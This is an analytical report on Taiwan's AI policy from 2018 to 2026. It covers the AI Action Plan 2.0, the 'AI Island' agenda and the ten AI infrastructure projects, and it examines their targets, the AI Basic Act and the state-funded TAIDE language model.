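# Taiwan's AI Action Plan 2.0 and Lai Ching-te's "AI Island" agenda

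## Taiwan's AI plans from 2018 to 2026

The AI Action Plan 2.0 is the Taiwanese cabinet's plan for artificial intelligence (AI) from 2023 to 2026. It follows an earlier plan for 2018 to 2021. In May 2024 the incoming president, Lai Ching-te, set the wider goal of making Taiwan an "AI Island", a country that develops and uses AI throughout its economy as well as building the hardware. A year later the cabinet began planning ten AI infrastructure projects to pursue this goal.

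The Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet, approves these plans. Premier Cho Jung-tai has headed it since 2024. Under it, the National Development Council (NDC) handles planning and coordinates the ministries, while the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) runs public research and the national supercomputers. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) is responsible for data governance, digital government services and the software industry. When the Control Yuan (監察院), the constitutional watchdog over government bodies, investigated Taiwan's work on language models, it treated government data as MODA's responsibility, the state-funded model TAIDE as the NSTC's, and coordination as the Executive Yuan's.

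The cabinet needs the parliament, the Legislative Yuan, to pass laws and the yearly budget. Lai's Democratic Progressive Party has no majority there, and the Kuomintang and the Taiwan People's Party can together outvote it. On the day Lai took office, the Taipei Times (2024) reported brawls in the chamber over opposition bills to tighten oversight of the cabinet.

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but its government worries about falling behind in AI software and everyday use. In *晶片驅動臺灣產業創新* (2025), a programme for spreading AI through industry, the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) wrote that Taiwan leads in chip manufacturing but is weak in innovative applications. It cited a 2023 ranking by the consultancy Capital Economics that put Taiwan only 14th among the economies likely to benefit from AI. Another 2023 index, discussed in the Taiwan FactCheck Center's *全球AI指數台灣僅排26*,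 placed Taiwan 26th of 62 countries, with Singapore third, South Korea sixth and Japan 12th.

The concern is also practical. According to MODA, companies find foreign cloud providers' general-purpose models expensive to connect to and not accurate enough for specialised work. Some fear a foreign monopoly, and many do not want to put sensitive data in the cloud. Factories are also losing experienced workers as the population ages, and small ones often lack the data, staff and money to adopt AI on their own.

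### The first plan, 2018 to 2021

Lai was premier when the cabinet approved the first Taiwan AI Action Plan on 18 January 2018 (Taiwan Today, *Cabinet approves plan to spur AI industry development*, 2018). An English page from the Ministry of Digital Affairs later gave the date as 18 June, probably by mistake. The cabinet planned to spend about NT$10 billion (then US$338 million) a year, CNA reported on the day of the approval in *Premier vows to turn Taiwan into AI technology leader*.

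The plan had five parts: training people, developing kinds of AI in which Taiwan could find a niche, supporting start-ups, adapting the law, and bringing AI into existing industries. Officials planned to train 1,000 advanced researchers and 5,000 other AI professionals by 2021, according to *Cabinet plans to develop the nation’s AI industry* on the government's AI Taiwan website. *AI International Innovation Hub*, on the same site, also lists a goal of 100 AI start-ups.

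The cabinet's Office of Science and Technology Policy reported the results in June 2023. The plan had received NT$40 billion, 33,000 people had completed training, and 48.7% of companies had deployed AI, according to AI Taiwan's *Executive Yuan announces artificial intelligence plan*. The office gave no count of start-ups, but it listed foreign investments: Google's Smart Taiwan initiative and a Microsoft research centre, both from 2018, and an AI design centre that the US chip-software company Synopsys opened in Hsinchu in 2020.

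The training figure is more than five times the original target of 6,000, but MODA describes the people trained as "AI application talent", which sounds like a broader group than the researchers and professionals specified in 2018. The company figure of 48.7% is harder to accept. The ministry document that repeats it also gives 2023 adoption rates of 12.3% for manufacturers and 32.5% for the digital economy, where adoption should be among the highest. Adoption is unlikely to have fallen that far in two years. The surveys probably counted different firms or defined "deploying" AI differently, but MODA does not explain the gap. The 48.7% is therefore a poor baseline for later comparisons.

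### The AI Action Plan 2.0

No national AI plan covered 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. Government documents give conflicting dates for the cabinet's approval of the next plan. One MODA document twice gives February 2023, then later gives April 2024. The later date cannot be the original approval, because the ministry had already told the legislature's finance committee in April 2023 that it was following the plan, and had listed all five of the plan's tasks, in *為因應金融業導入人工智慧（Artificial Intelligence）科技* (2023). February 2023 is the most likely date. Press reports give June 2023, which is when the plan was publicly announced.

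The vision has three parts: to use AI to transform and upgrade industry, to use it to improve social welfare, and to make Taiwan a rising force in AI worldwide. Five tasks follow from it:

- improving and enlarging the pool of talent;
- deepening technology and developing industry;
- improving the operating environment, which includes law and testing;
- raising Taiwan's international influence;
- responding to social and ethical questions.

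The last task was not in the 2018 plan. AI Taiwan reports that officials wanted to study how AI changes jobs and to use it to address labour shortages, the strains of a "hyper-aging society" and greenhouse gas emissions.

No single ministry runs the plan. The cabinet's science office announced it, but MODA described it as the NSTC's framework. In *布局臺灣、展望世界 扎根未來科技創新* (吳, 2024), the head of the NSTC presented it to university presidents alongside a much larger chip programme worth NT$300 billion over ten years. MODA's part of the plan covers training, technology, industrial use and testing. The ministry works with international companies on AI courses in senior high and vocational schools, has developed software that lets firms build AI systems from small amounts of data, and sets up working groups with trade associations to find uses for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or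 code). The Ministry of Economic Affairs handles much of the work with manufacturers. The NDC (國發會) coordinates the work on skills. Its *國家人才競爭力躍升方案*, a plan to make the workforce more competitive, drew on seven ministries and agencies and cited the AI Action Plan 2.0 as the government's means of upgrading industry.

The government set up some of the institutions it had promised, including MODA's AI Evaluation Center, which opened in December 2023 and develops methods for testing AI applications (Taipei Times, *Government outlines AI program plans*). In June 2023 the cabinet said it would present a draft AI basic act that September, but it did not approve one until August 2025. The legislature passed the AI Basic Act in December 2025.

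The plan aimed for an AI industry worth more than NT$250 billion (about US$8.2 billion). PPC Land's *Taiwan drafts AI Basic Act amid chip dominance and regulatory gaps* gives the deadline as 2026, the plan's last year. What counts as "the AI industry" is unclear, and this matters a great deal because Taiwan's factories build AI servers and chips. In August 2024 the NDC announced a 2026 goal four times as high, over NT$1 trillion (Focus Taiwan, 2024). The NDC probably used a wider definition, since eighteen months of growth could hardly explain the difference. MODA, for instance, has told legislators of a joint 2026 goal for AI, information security and software, though the NDC valued information security separately.

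The plan ends this month, December 2026. No official result against the NT$250 billion target is known yet, although a ministry may have an unpublished figure or release one after the year ends. Without a published definition of what counts toward the target, a figure above NT$250 billion would be weak evidence that Taiwan had become stronger in software, since hardware sales alone might be enough to reach it.

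### The "AI Island"

Lai introduced the phrase "AI island" to a national audience in his inaugural address of 20 May 2024. He said Taiwan was already a "silicon island" and "must do all we can" to become an AI one. The Presidential Office's *Inaugural Address of ROC 16th-term President Lai Ching-te* (2024) calls for Taiwan to adapt AI for industry, with faster innovation and more applications, and to adapt industry for AI, using computing power to strengthen the nation, the military, the workforce and the economy. Alongside the AI passage are promises to reach net-zero emissions by 2050 and to help small and medium-sized businesses, but the AI passage itself gives no figure or date.

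The address also named "Five Trusted Industry Sectors" that the government would develop: semiconductors, AI, military equipment, security and surveillance, and next-generation communications. Lai had proposed the same five in August 2023, when he was vice president. "Trusted" refers to Taiwan's place in the supply chains of other democracies, where buyers want alternatives to Chinese suppliers.

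Two weeks after the inauguration, Lai gave more concrete plans at Computex, Taipei's annual computer trade show. Shan (2024), in *President vows to turn Taiwan into ‘AI island’*, reported three policies. The government would secure a reliable electricity supply and build data centres. It would also build supercomputers for companies, public institutions and universities to share. These would add to one that the US chip designer Nvidia was donating and that the chipmaker TSMC had agreed to pay to run. Finally, the government would keep training people for the chip and AI industries. Lai hoped that more than a million small and medium-sized companies would use AI, so that the "AI island" would be more than "a conceptual goal".

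The hope that a million companies will adopt AI is the closest thing to a measurable target in either speech, and it goes far beyond what ministries later committed to do. In the industrial programme the cabinet approved in March 2025, the Ministry of Economic Affairs' technology department set a target of getting 1,400 firms to use its AI services and models by 2028. Other parts of the programme reach more companies through contests, training and trade associations, but most of the million would have to adopt AI without direct help.

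In the summer of 2024, Premier Cho told deputy ministers that the government would train 200,000 people in AI-related skills over eight years. Taiwan Today's *Premier Cho pledges to employ AI in government* (2024) dates his remarks to 7 August. Hetherington's *AI, defense funding to be increased* reports that Cho also announced a 14.9% rise in the science and technology budget. The rise included an extra NT$17 billion for semiconductors, NT$10 billion for AI and NT$10 billion for space communications. A separate "assistance fund" of NT$22 billion was to be shared among the five trusted sectors. A promotion plan for the sectors followed in September, and MODA still lists it among its guiding policies in its work plan for 2027.

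### From the slogan to the ten projects

The same month, a Taipei Times editorial called Lai's inaugural appeal a "vague call to action", but said a plan for carrying it out was taking shape and credited the government with "genuine and considered determination". It cited as progress a five-year, NT$36 billion fund for chips and computing centres, a new national supercomputer that had started up in July, and a university alliance offering students a certificate in AI. Its main criticism was that there were few proposals for reconciling industry's demand for steady, cheap power with the government's commitments to its climate goals and to giving up nuclear energy. It also warned that budgets would achieve little unless officials, teachers and employees could put them to use.

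The government's next steps addressed that last warning better than the one about power. In October 2024 MODA sent the legislature a five-year plan for AI in public administration, to start in 2026 (Taipei Times, 2024). In February 2025 the cabinet published guidelines for how agencies may use generative AI. The industrial programme of March 2025 set adoption targets that outsiders can check. By 2028, AI should be in use at 50% of manufacturers, up from 12.3% in 2023, and across 50% of the digital economy, up from 32.5%. These are better targets than the NT$250 billion because they measure the weakness the government says it wants to fix. They are also steep, since manufacturers would have to quadruple their rate of use in five years. In May 2025 a change to the tax rules made investment in AI eligible for tax credits.

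On 20 May 2025, a year to the day after the inauguration, Cho announced at the opening of Computex that the NSTC, the NDC and other ministries were drafting ten major AI projects, according to 張 (2025). The name recalls the ten great public works of the 1970s. A few weeks later, the Taipei Times reported, the NSTC said the draft included intelligent robots, quantum technology, silicon photonics (moving data between chips with light) and "sovereign AI", meaning AI built and run under Taiwan's own control. Much of the draft's content already existed. The cabinet had approved the robot programme the month before, a national quantum team was in place, and the government was already building supercomputers in Tainan and Hsinchu. Lai's inaugural address had also promised investment in robotics and quantum computing.

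The ten projects began largely as a gathering of existing programmes under one name, with room for new ones. They overlap with the AI Action Plan 2.0 and did not formally replace it. *荷蘭 World Summit AI論壇參訪行程* (王, 2025), a November 2025 travel report by an NSTC section chief, describes the 2023 plan as developing AI technology and its use in industry, and the ten projects as extending that use further into every trade and creating new markets. The emphasis has since shifted toward the ten projects. MODA names them and the five trusted industries as policies behind its work for 2027, but not the expiring plan.

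Taiwan's next national AI framework will be based on the AI Basic Act, which came into force in January 2026. Cho later announced a national AI strategy committee and the country's first AI development blueprint, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan to establish national AI strategy committee* (2026). In May, Chung (2026) reported in *Executive Yuan announces new AI committee* that the NSTC is responsible for drafting national AI development guidelines for the committee.

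## The ten AI infrastructure projects and the economic case for them

Taiwan's economy grew 8.76% in 2025 as the world bought chips and servers for AI. Lai justifies the ten projects by arguing that Taiwan cannot rely on hardware alone for growth. Taiwan News reported that he made this argument at a Taiwan Institute of Economic Research forum in July 2026, where he also compared AI to the steam engine. He said Taiwan had profited from becoming a major builder of AI infrastructure, but that using AI to build up Taiwan itself was the sustainable way to grow (中央社's *人工智慧推升經濟 賴總統：AI建設台灣為永續之道* (2026)).

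Jan Fang-guan, deputy head of the NDC, made a fuller argument in a lecture reported by 王 (2026), in *從半導體強國邁向智慧科技國家 詹方冠解析AI新十大建設推動策略*. Like MODA, Jan described Taiwan as strong in chips but weak in AI applications. Low birth rates and an ageing population are shrinking its workforce just as its companies need to modernise. Taiwan's rivals are also spending heavily. South Korea has announced the purchase of 260,000 graphics processors, and the European Union plans five large AI supercomputers. Jan said that the public works of the 1970s had moved Taiwan from farming and light industry into heavy industry, and that AI should drive the next such change.

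Cho puts more weight on Taiwan's standing abroad. When he presented the projects in July 2025, he wrote that Taiwan would use its chip and electronics industries to become a global AI influencer and a "smart technology island", according to the Taipei Times. In PDIS's *Premier Cho pledges to continue developing AI in Taiwan*, he also pointed to traditional manufacturers, which he said were already making progress after years of AI upgrades.

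The ageing workforce is the strongest argument for the projects, because factories that cannot replace their retiring technicians need automation whether or not the chip boom lasts. The comparison with the 1970s is weaker, because the state could build motorways, ports and a steel mill itself, but it cannot adopt AI on behalf of a million private companies.

### What the projects contain

The list changed several times. In mid-2025 Yennun Huang, the minister at MODA (數位發展部), described separate projects for bringing AI to a million firms, for smart government and data, and for balance between regions. A magazine column by 洪 counted six infrastructure projects alongside the four technologies in the NSTC's draft. Cho's July version had only three core technologies, with sovereign AI placed beside computing infrastructure. The current version has three headings:

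- Smart applications (智慧應用): smart living for everyone (全民智慧生活圈), smart applications in every trade (百工百業智慧應用), and development of the AI and digital industry (AI數位產業發展).
- Key technologies (關鍵技術): silicon photonics, quantum technology and AI robots.
- Digital foundations (數位基磐): sovereign AI and computing power, data governance, talent, and capital.

In his lecture, Jan named the projects under the first two headings. The names of the four foundations follow the NDC's account in Chen's *From “Silicon Shield Island” to a “Capital Hub”* and are descriptions more than formal titles. Regional balance was still in Cho's July list but no longer has its own project.

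Jan said the government wants to handle applications differently this time because many earlier smart-city schemes never got beyond scattered demonstrations. The new public services, he said, should reach a million users. He gave the example of medicine, where Taiwanese AI can already detect diabetic eye disease and lung cancer in medical images. The government now wants to connect hospitals' data and send scans between hospitals over an all-optical network with almost no delay. For manufacturers, it plans advisory teams, trial production lines and AI models built for particular industries.

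Silicon photonics matters for AI because large models run on many chips at once, and sending data among them as electric signals takes time and power. According to Jan's slides, using light instead gives eight times the speed with 80% less power. The government plans a testing platform that meets international standards and wants Taiwan to produce the key materials itself. TSMC is already among the leaders, but most of the other Taiwanese firms in the field are small. Jan told Chen that finding capital was one of the small firms' greatest worries, while large foreign companies make acquisitions worth US$3 billion to US$5 billion.

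The capital project is meant to help with this. Cho's goal is more than NT$100 billion in venture capital, but the project started small. Between late March and November 2025, a start-up scheme run by the National Development Fund and MODA invested NT$61 million in three companies and attracted about NT$230 million in private investment. Other public programmes had put NT$2.4 billion into 129 AI companies.

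In quantum computing, the government plans a pilot production line for superconducting chips, cloud access to quantum computers, and encryption that can withstand quantum attacks. Jan acknowledged that full commercial use is still some way off, but said the technology could upend finance, medicine and security once it matures. Quantum computing is therefore the hardest of the three technologies to connect to an economic target for 2028.

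Robots are closer to the market, and their budget is clearer. The cabinet plans to spend NT$20 billion on them from 2026 to 2029, according to *AI新十大建設*, the news site 鉅亨網's running file on the projects. Research, testing and manufacturing will centre on Shalun, Liujia and Liuying in Tainan, while machine-tool and aerospace firms in central Taiwan supply parts and control systems. The government wants to use robots first in restaurants, logistics, health care and disaster rescue, where labour is short or the work is dangerous. Lai also includes drones and unmanned boats in this work.

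### The targets for 2028 and 2040

Lai gave the main goals for 2040 in a speech at the opening of a Google engineering centre, which Taiwan's Office of the President published as *President Lai attends opening of Google’s AI Infrastructure Engineering Center in Taiwan* (2025). A month earlier, NDC head Yeh Chun-hsien had given the legislature interim figures for 2028, which 鉅亨網 reported. The table combines these with later statements by Lai and Jan.

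| Measure | By 2028 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Output value | NT$7 trillion | Over NT$15 trillion |
| Jobs | 180,000, described as high-paying | 500,000 |
| Manufacturers using AI | 50%, up from about 20% | No figure |
| Small and medium-sized firms helped | No figure | 1 million |
| People trained or recruited | 400,000, counting repeat participants | No figure |
| International AI laboratories | No figure | 3 |

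The target for manufacturers, 50% using AI by the end of 2028, is the easiest to check. Their rate of AI use rose from 12.3% in 2023 to about 20%, the government's goal for the end of 2025. Reaching 50% would require growth of about ten percentage points a year, up from roughly four. Cheap generative AI could make this possible, but how much that would mean depends on whether a factory whose office staff use a chatbot counts the same as one that runs its production line with AI.

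Sources often report the jobs target differently. Lai and Yeh spoke of 500,000 jobs. In January 2026, *Lai sets goal of cultivating 500,000 'AI professionals' by 2040* (Wen and Huang, 2026) reported a goal of training that many people, and the central bank (中央銀行) has written of training a million. The difference matters because the state can pay to train people, but the jobs will exist only if employers want to hire. The 400,000 figure for 2028 is even looser because it counts participations (人次), so someone who takes two courses may count twice, and it includes specialists recruited from abroad.

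News reports also differ on the goal for a million firms. TVBS News' *Taiwan targets AI integration for 1 million SMEs by 2040* (2025) describes it as bringing AI into a million small and medium-sized enterprises. Taiwan News reported it as helping at least a million complete their "digital transformation", which a shop could arguably do by adding online ordering, without using AI.

### What NT$15 trillion could mean

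The headline figure, about US$475 billion, is the hardest to interpret. Lai's speech at the Google centre, Yeh's report to the legislature and Jan's lecture do not define it or give a baseline or method. The full plan, which MODA (數位發展部) lists as the AI新十大建設推動方案, may include these details. Without them, the only way to test the figure is to try different interpretations of it.

The NT$15 trillion figure is unlikely to be a cumulative total for 2026 to 2040. Such a total would average NT$1 trillion a year, or about 4% of Taiwan's 2024 GDP of roughly NT$25 trillion, which is large but not absurd for a programme of this size. But reaching the 2028 target of NT$7 trillion would then require about NT$2.3 trillion a year for three years, leaving less than NT$0.7 trillion a year for the next twelve. The benefits of spreading AI through an economy should grow with time, not fall by more than two-thirds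 after three years.

If the figures are instead yearly output, they imply steadier growth of about 6.6% a year, from NT$7 trillion in 2028 to NT$15 trillion in 2040. How ambitious the targets are then depends on whether they include chips. Taiwan's semiconductor industry alone produced NT$6.5 trillion in 2025, according to Executive Yuan figures in the Taipei Times (2026). If the targets include chips, that industry would reach the 2028 target by growing 2.5% a year and the 2040 target by growing 5.7% a year, even if the ten projects achieved nothing. If they exclude chips, Taiwan would need to build an AI industry larger than its present chip industry by 2028, though the NDC's goal for the AI industry in 2026 was only a little over NT$1 trillion.

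A third possibility is that the government means output beyond what Taiwan would have produced anyway. This would be the most meaningful measure but also the most demanding, because it requires a forecast of the economy without the projects, which officials have not offered.

Output value normally counts a product's full price, while GDP counts only the value added in Taiwan. A company that buys NT$90 of parts from abroad and sells the finished server for NT$100 adds NT$100 to output but only NT$10 to GDP. Server assembly can therefore raise output value quickly while adding much less to wages and profits at home. For this reason, even comparing NT$1 trillion a year with GDP probably overstates the projects' contribution to the economy.

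The numbers fit best if the target measures yearly output, including hardware. In that case, Taiwan could reach it mainly by selling more chips and servers, even though Lai says he wants to reduce the country's dependence on them. The earlier NT$250 billion target has the same weakness.

### Growth that depends on hardware

The main economic objection is that exports of chips and servers are driving growth so strongly that any effect of the ten projects is hard to see. In August 2025 the government's statistics office expected the economy to grow 4.45% that year. It grew 8.76%, before the projects had properly begun. At the end of October 2026 Cho put full-year growth at 11.06%, after an estimated 14.36% in the third quarter. Planned spending on the projects for 2026 was about NT$31 billion, around 0.1% of GDP, so it can explain at most a very small part of this growth.

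The boom is also uneven. The same August 2025 forecast projected that goods exports would rise 24% and private consumption only 0.85%. Some of the weakness in consumption was temporary, because people were putting off buying cars until they knew what would happen to import tariffs. But the gap is wide enough to support the worry that most of the gains stay with exporters and their suppliers.

In November 2026 the European Chamber of Commerce Taiwan made this "two-track economy" the theme of its annual policy paper. *平衡AI熱潮！歐洲商會提237項建言 促台灣經濟雙軌匯流* (林, 2026) reports that the chamber made 237 recommendations, on matters including AI governance, recruitment, energy and health care. The chamber urged the government to narrow the gap between industries and spread the gains from AI across all of them, partly to protect the economy if the AI boom turns out to be a bubble. Yeh's reply did little to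 address uneven growth. He cited figures on growing trade with Europe and promised looser regulation, and 三立新聞網's *台歐雙邊貿易近750億鎂 這產業有8成融資保障* reports that he also promised to push ahead with AI applications.

Lai has a better answer because he largely accepts the diagnosis. He sees the uneven boom as a reason for the projects, and thinks results due by 2040 should not be judged by growth in 2026. He has also said that public spending is meant to attract private investment, 鉅亨網 reported in December 2025, so the budget alone understates the possible effect. This is reasonable, but it makes the case harder to test because officials would need to show which private investments would not have happened otherwise.

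The most direct policy for spreading the gains is a NT$100 billion programme for small firms and traditional industries, which Lai presented in the spring of 2026. According to 陳 (2026), in *賴清德談國安與經濟藍圖 力推AI建設千億助企業轉型*, the programme is meant to pay for digital upgrades and innovation and set up a platform through which large companies help smaller ones. Together with the ten projects, it is supposed to help a million firms by 2040.

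NT$100 billion spread evenly over a million firms is NT$100,000 each, or about US$3,100. That might buy software subscriptions and some training, but not a robot or a rebuilt production line. The programme could do more by concentrating on fewer firms or by paying for tools that many can share, and the platform with large companies could help with the sharing. To reach a million firms by 2040, the programme would have to add nearly 70,000 a year from now. Lai said in July that the legislature had not yet approved the related budgets.

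The government also plans to share the boom directly by paying every resident NT$10,000 in cash, which Cho calls an AI dividend for everyone. The money is part of a NT$607.6 billion supplementary budget. At the start of November 2026, Cho hoped the legislature would pass the budget that month so that payments could begin before the Lunar New Year. A cash payment of the same size in 2025 cost NT$236 billion, more than twice as much as the entire programme for small firms. The new payment would reach households much sooner than the ten projects could, but it would not make small manufacturers more productive.

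## Trustworthy AI and Traditional Chinese models: the aim and the dispute

The Taiwanese government wants the AI it promotes to be "trustworthy". Like other governments, it wants systems to work reliably, protect personal data and treat people fairly. But Taiwanese officials also want AI that knows Taiwan's language, law and history and does not give users a Chinese view of them. The government pursues safety mainly through testing and guidelines. For the cultural aim, it funds its own language models, which learn to produce language from large amounts of text. Most of the dispute is about these models.

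### Tests, rules and the AI Basic Act

MODA set up the AI Evaluation Center with the National Institute of Cyber Security and the Industrial Technology Research Institute. According to Yu, Hsieh and Liu (2026), in *The Enactment of Taiwan AI Basic Act*, Taiwan's evaluators examine whether a system is fair, secure, transparent and hard to misuse, as well as how well it performs. With language models, the main worries are false statements, leaks of private data and prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. Testers therefore try such prompts and check whether the model still follows safety guidelines. Agencies and companies had begun submitting systems to the centre by early 2025, the Taipei Times reported. Yu and colleagues wrote their account in a series led by Taiwan's representative office in Singapore and give no test results, so it is hard to tell how strict the centre is.

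The strictest rules for government offices concern products that could threaten national security. In early 2025 the cabinet banned agencies from using the Chinese AI system DeepSeek, and a week later it presented its guidelines on generative AI. An agency that wants to use a risky product must give its reasons and get approval from its own chief cybersecurity official, those of higher authorities, and MODA. It may then run the product only on computers that hold no sensitive data and have no internet connection. Public universities can apply to use DeepSeek for research.

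Officials seem to make little use of the AI platform the government provides for them. In November 2026 a MODA department head told legislators that central ministries use about 100 million tokens a year on it, according to 報新聞's *個資外洩頻傳 林宜敬：72小時內修補、通報、通知客戶* (2026). Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. If 100,000 officials shared that total equally, each would use about a page of text per year. Officials may also be using other services.

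The AI Basic Act sets out seven principles. AI should be sustainable and improve people's lives, leave humans in control, and protect privacy and handle data responsibly. It should also be secure, explainable and fair, and someone must be accountable for what it does. Focus Taiwan's *AI Basic Act passed, tries to balance AI promotion with social welfare* (2025) pointed out that the Act has no provisions for enforcing these principles. Ministries must write the detailed rules, and Cho has given them until January 2028, Focus Taiwan reported in May 2026. Agencies had to assess the risks of their own AI use by July and have a year to set up internal controls. MODA published a framework in July to help them, which lists 20 kinds of risk. 中央社 reported that it groups them into flaws in a system's design, problems in its use, and effects on society and the environment.

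The strategy committee required by the Act first met on 23 June 2026. It chose education, health care, finance and justice as the fields in which to demonstrate sovereign AI, according to 中央社. Two members, the Kuomintang mayors of Taipei and Taichung, were absent (NOWnews, 2026, *卓榮泰主持國家AI戰略委員會首次會議*). The NSTC does not appear to have published the national AI development guidelines by early December 2026.

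### The case for a national model

The Ministry of Digital Affairs' statement *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading* lists safeguarding "national cultural values" among the Act's aims. Officials fear that foreign models will erode these values because developers train them on so little Taiwanese text. Taiwan writes Chinese in Traditional characters, while China uses Simplified ones. In December 2024 the NSTC told the Control Yuan that Traditional Chinese probably makes up less than 0.1% of the training data of OpenAI's models, compared with up to 2% for Simplified Chinese.

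In October 2023, Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, released a test model for Traditional Chinese, then withdrew it after it gave controversial answers that reflected training data from China. A Taiwanese institution had built the model, so the incident illustrates the importance of training data more than that of the developers' nationality. Yuh-Jye Lee, a researcher at the academy, reached the same conclusion and called for a proper collection of Taiwanese text.

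Some advocates worry about American influence as well. Chien Lee-feng, an industry adviser to the cabinet, warned that ChatGPT draws on English material even when it answers in Chinese, so its users could absorb American views without noticing. He also feared that every app in the world would one day run on the same two or three models. He thought the immediate danger for Taiwan was that these models would leave it out.

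Isabel Hou, then head of the Taiwan AI Academy Foundation and now a deputy minister at MODA, compared adapting a foreign model to teaching a foreign student who keeps an accent no matter how long the lessons last. Her comparison supports training a model from scratch, which Taiwan's main project does not do. 戴豪君, a scholar at Shih Hsin University, takes a more modest view of sovereignty. He argued in Newtalk's *AI 主權非「全都自己來」* (2026) that no country has to build everything itself, from chips to models, and that Taiwan should begin by identifying its strengths and weaknesses.

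### TAIDE and the specialised models

The NSTC started TAIDE in April 2023. Its developers take a foreign company's model, released for others to modify, and train it further on Traditional Chinese text they have permission to use. They began with Meta's LLaMA, according to Yang's *NSTC releases new AI language model*, and have since moved to Google's Gemma. This is far cheaper than training a large model from scratch, but TAIDE still relies heavily on data that Meta or Google chose, so Hou's comparison to a foreign student fits it too.

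The developers focused on five tasks: translating from Chinese into English, translating from English into Chinese, writing articles, writing letters and summarising. The newest version in the *Key Research and Development Activities Timeline*, a list of TAIDE releases, dates from 13 February 2026. It has 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. It is small enough for many organisations to run on their own machines, which suits those that do not want to send sensitive data abroad. The developers added high-quality Taiwanese text to improve the model's knowledge of local culture, geography and history. They also wanted its Chinese to sound less like a translation.

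A successor may be on the way. The programme for DIGITIMES's November event *從研發到產業｜共築台灣AI創新生態系* (2026) included a talk by the head of Academia Sinica's computer science institute on a new "multimodal" sovereign model, one that handles more than text.

Most known users of TAIDE are universities, software companies and public bodies. National Chung Hsing University built a search system for farming knowledge on it, and the Ministry of Education has used it to check reports in a student AI competition. In *生成式人工智慧與量子計算智慧工具於台英語人機互動學習應用*, 李 and colleagues (2026) combined TAIDE with Taiwanese speech recognition to teach English and Taiwanese, which many people in Taiwan speak alongside Mandarin. To attract more users, the national supercomputing centre offered new users of its development platform NT$20,000 in computing credit, according to DIGITIMES's *TAIWAN AI RAP｜智匯百業賦能計畫*. The platform supports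 TAIDE and other open models.

The government is also backing models for particular professions. It is developing FinLLM with 16 financial institutions, and the model is meant to reflect Taiwan's financial regulations and how banks there assess loans, 王 reported from Jan's lecture. The Ministry of Justice is introducing its own model in three stages over three years to help staff search and process about 16 million cases a year, according to 鉅亨網.

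These projects have a clearer purpose than a general chatbot. Taiwanese law differs from Chinese law even where the vocabulary is similar, and neither prosecutors nor banks can freely send their files to a foreign company. A specialised model can be worth having without beating the best commercial models at everything, but it must outperform the simpler option of connecting an existing model to a database of Taiwanese laws and documents. According to Yu and colleagues, many Taiwanese companies already do this with their own records.

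### What the Control Yuan found

The Academia Sinica incident led the Control Yuan to investigate how the government was supporting language models. Its April 2025 report faulted MODA and the Executive Yuan, mainly over data. TAIDE's developers had obtained only 58 public-sector datasets, 13 of them from government periodicals, by negotiating with each agency separately. Only two of the 58, a finance ministry glossary and a list of tourist sights in Tainan, were available in full on the government's open-data platform. The investigators compared this with a historian's description of the Ming dynasty, in which supplies travelled along countless short routes that nobody managed as a whole.

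The platform had more than 50,000 datasets at the time, but most were statistics or lists, which are of little use for teaching a model to write. In the report's most striking example of poor coordination, MODA offered TAIDE's developers about 1,692 datasets after a meeting in August 2023, and they used none, probably for this reason. Turning down unsuitable data was reasonable, but the NSTC gave little feedback and MODA did not know what had become of its offer, so neither side learned what the other needed or could provide.

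Government websites were also of little help. Of 186 that MODA checked, only four allowed anyone to copy their content without conditions. Three belonged to MODA and its agencies, and the fourth to Yunlin County. That 2% somewhat overstates the problem, because other sites allow copying on conditions such as naming the source. But the terms were often unclear, and some agencies did not own the rights to text that contractors had written for them, so the developers had to ask each time. The Central News Agency, which the investigators counted as part of the public sector, wanted payment, while the private news site ETtoday gave its text for free.

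The investigators also worried about staffing. TAIDE's full-time engineers fell from six in its first phase to two in its second, and its part-time researchers fell from 32 to 22. Because commercial developers were releasing new models every few months, the investigators found the cuts hard to justify. They asked the cabinet to consider whether TAIDE should remain a temporary project.

Outside critics had raised similar doubts by May 2023, a month after TAIDE began, when the National Audit Office relayed their complaints that the project had too little money and computing power, no clear operating model and far less data than its foreign rivals. The Control Yuan's findings support the complaint about data but are less clear about demand. In 2024 MODA gave 60 software companies and start-ups access to computing power, and 22 of them, just over a third, chose to adapt TAIDE. Its share among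 companies that needed a language model was probably higher, because some of the 60 were working on problems such as flood prediction and air pollution detection, for which a language model would be an odd choice.

### The government's reply and what has changed

The NSTC told the investigators that TAIDE was built for its five tasks, not to replace commercial models or compete with them for users. It pointed to the Japanese and Singaporean governments, which support open models that local companies build into their own products. The Singaporean firm NCS, for example, uses the SEA-LION model to translate legal compliance material into other Southeast Asian languages.

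This is a sensible role for a small public model, but TAIDE still has to compete with commercial services. The Control Yuan noted that these services already come with cloud storage, security and copyright guarantees, and that organisations rarely switch once they have settled on a system. TAIDE cannot do much to preserve Taiwanese culture if few people use it. Despite the staff cuts, its developers have released two new versions since the report.

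MODA first argued in its defence that the open-data platform exists to publish data for everyone, not to collect it for one project. It also promised a law to promote the innovative use of data. Lin Yi-jing, then deputy minister and now minister, said the law would make data free to use, protect officials from liability for releasing it, and let researchers experiment under relaxed rules. He conceded that it would contain no penalties, so an agency could still refuse to release its data.

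MODA was still drafting the bill in February 2025 and did not send it to the cabinet until March 2026. In October, the ministry's website still described it as awaiting the cabinet's review, according to *數發部研議AI資料使用報酬,費率與分配方式待訂* (林承志, 2026).

The shared training corpus has moved much faster. MODA opened it in December 2025 with 600 million tokens. A year later it had 6.5 billion tokens in more than 8,000 datasets, and over 200 government bodies had taken part, according to 報新聞's *台灣主權AI語料庫近一年成長逾10倍 規模達65億Tokens* (2026). The corpus addresses the complaint that TAIDE's developers had to go from office to office. By August, 59 people and organisations, including the computer maker Asus, had applied to use it, according to 三立新聞網.

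The size of the corpus is a poorer guide to its value for preserving culture. About 3.5 billion tokens, more than half of the total, come from the Ministry of Environment and cover subjects such as water quality and climate research. A model can learn Taiwanese terms and place names from environmental reports, but not much about how people talk or what they read. The first batch of texts in and about Hakka, the language of one of Taiwan's largest minorities, added about 20 million tokens in July 2026, 鉅亨網 reported. That is 0.3% of the present total.

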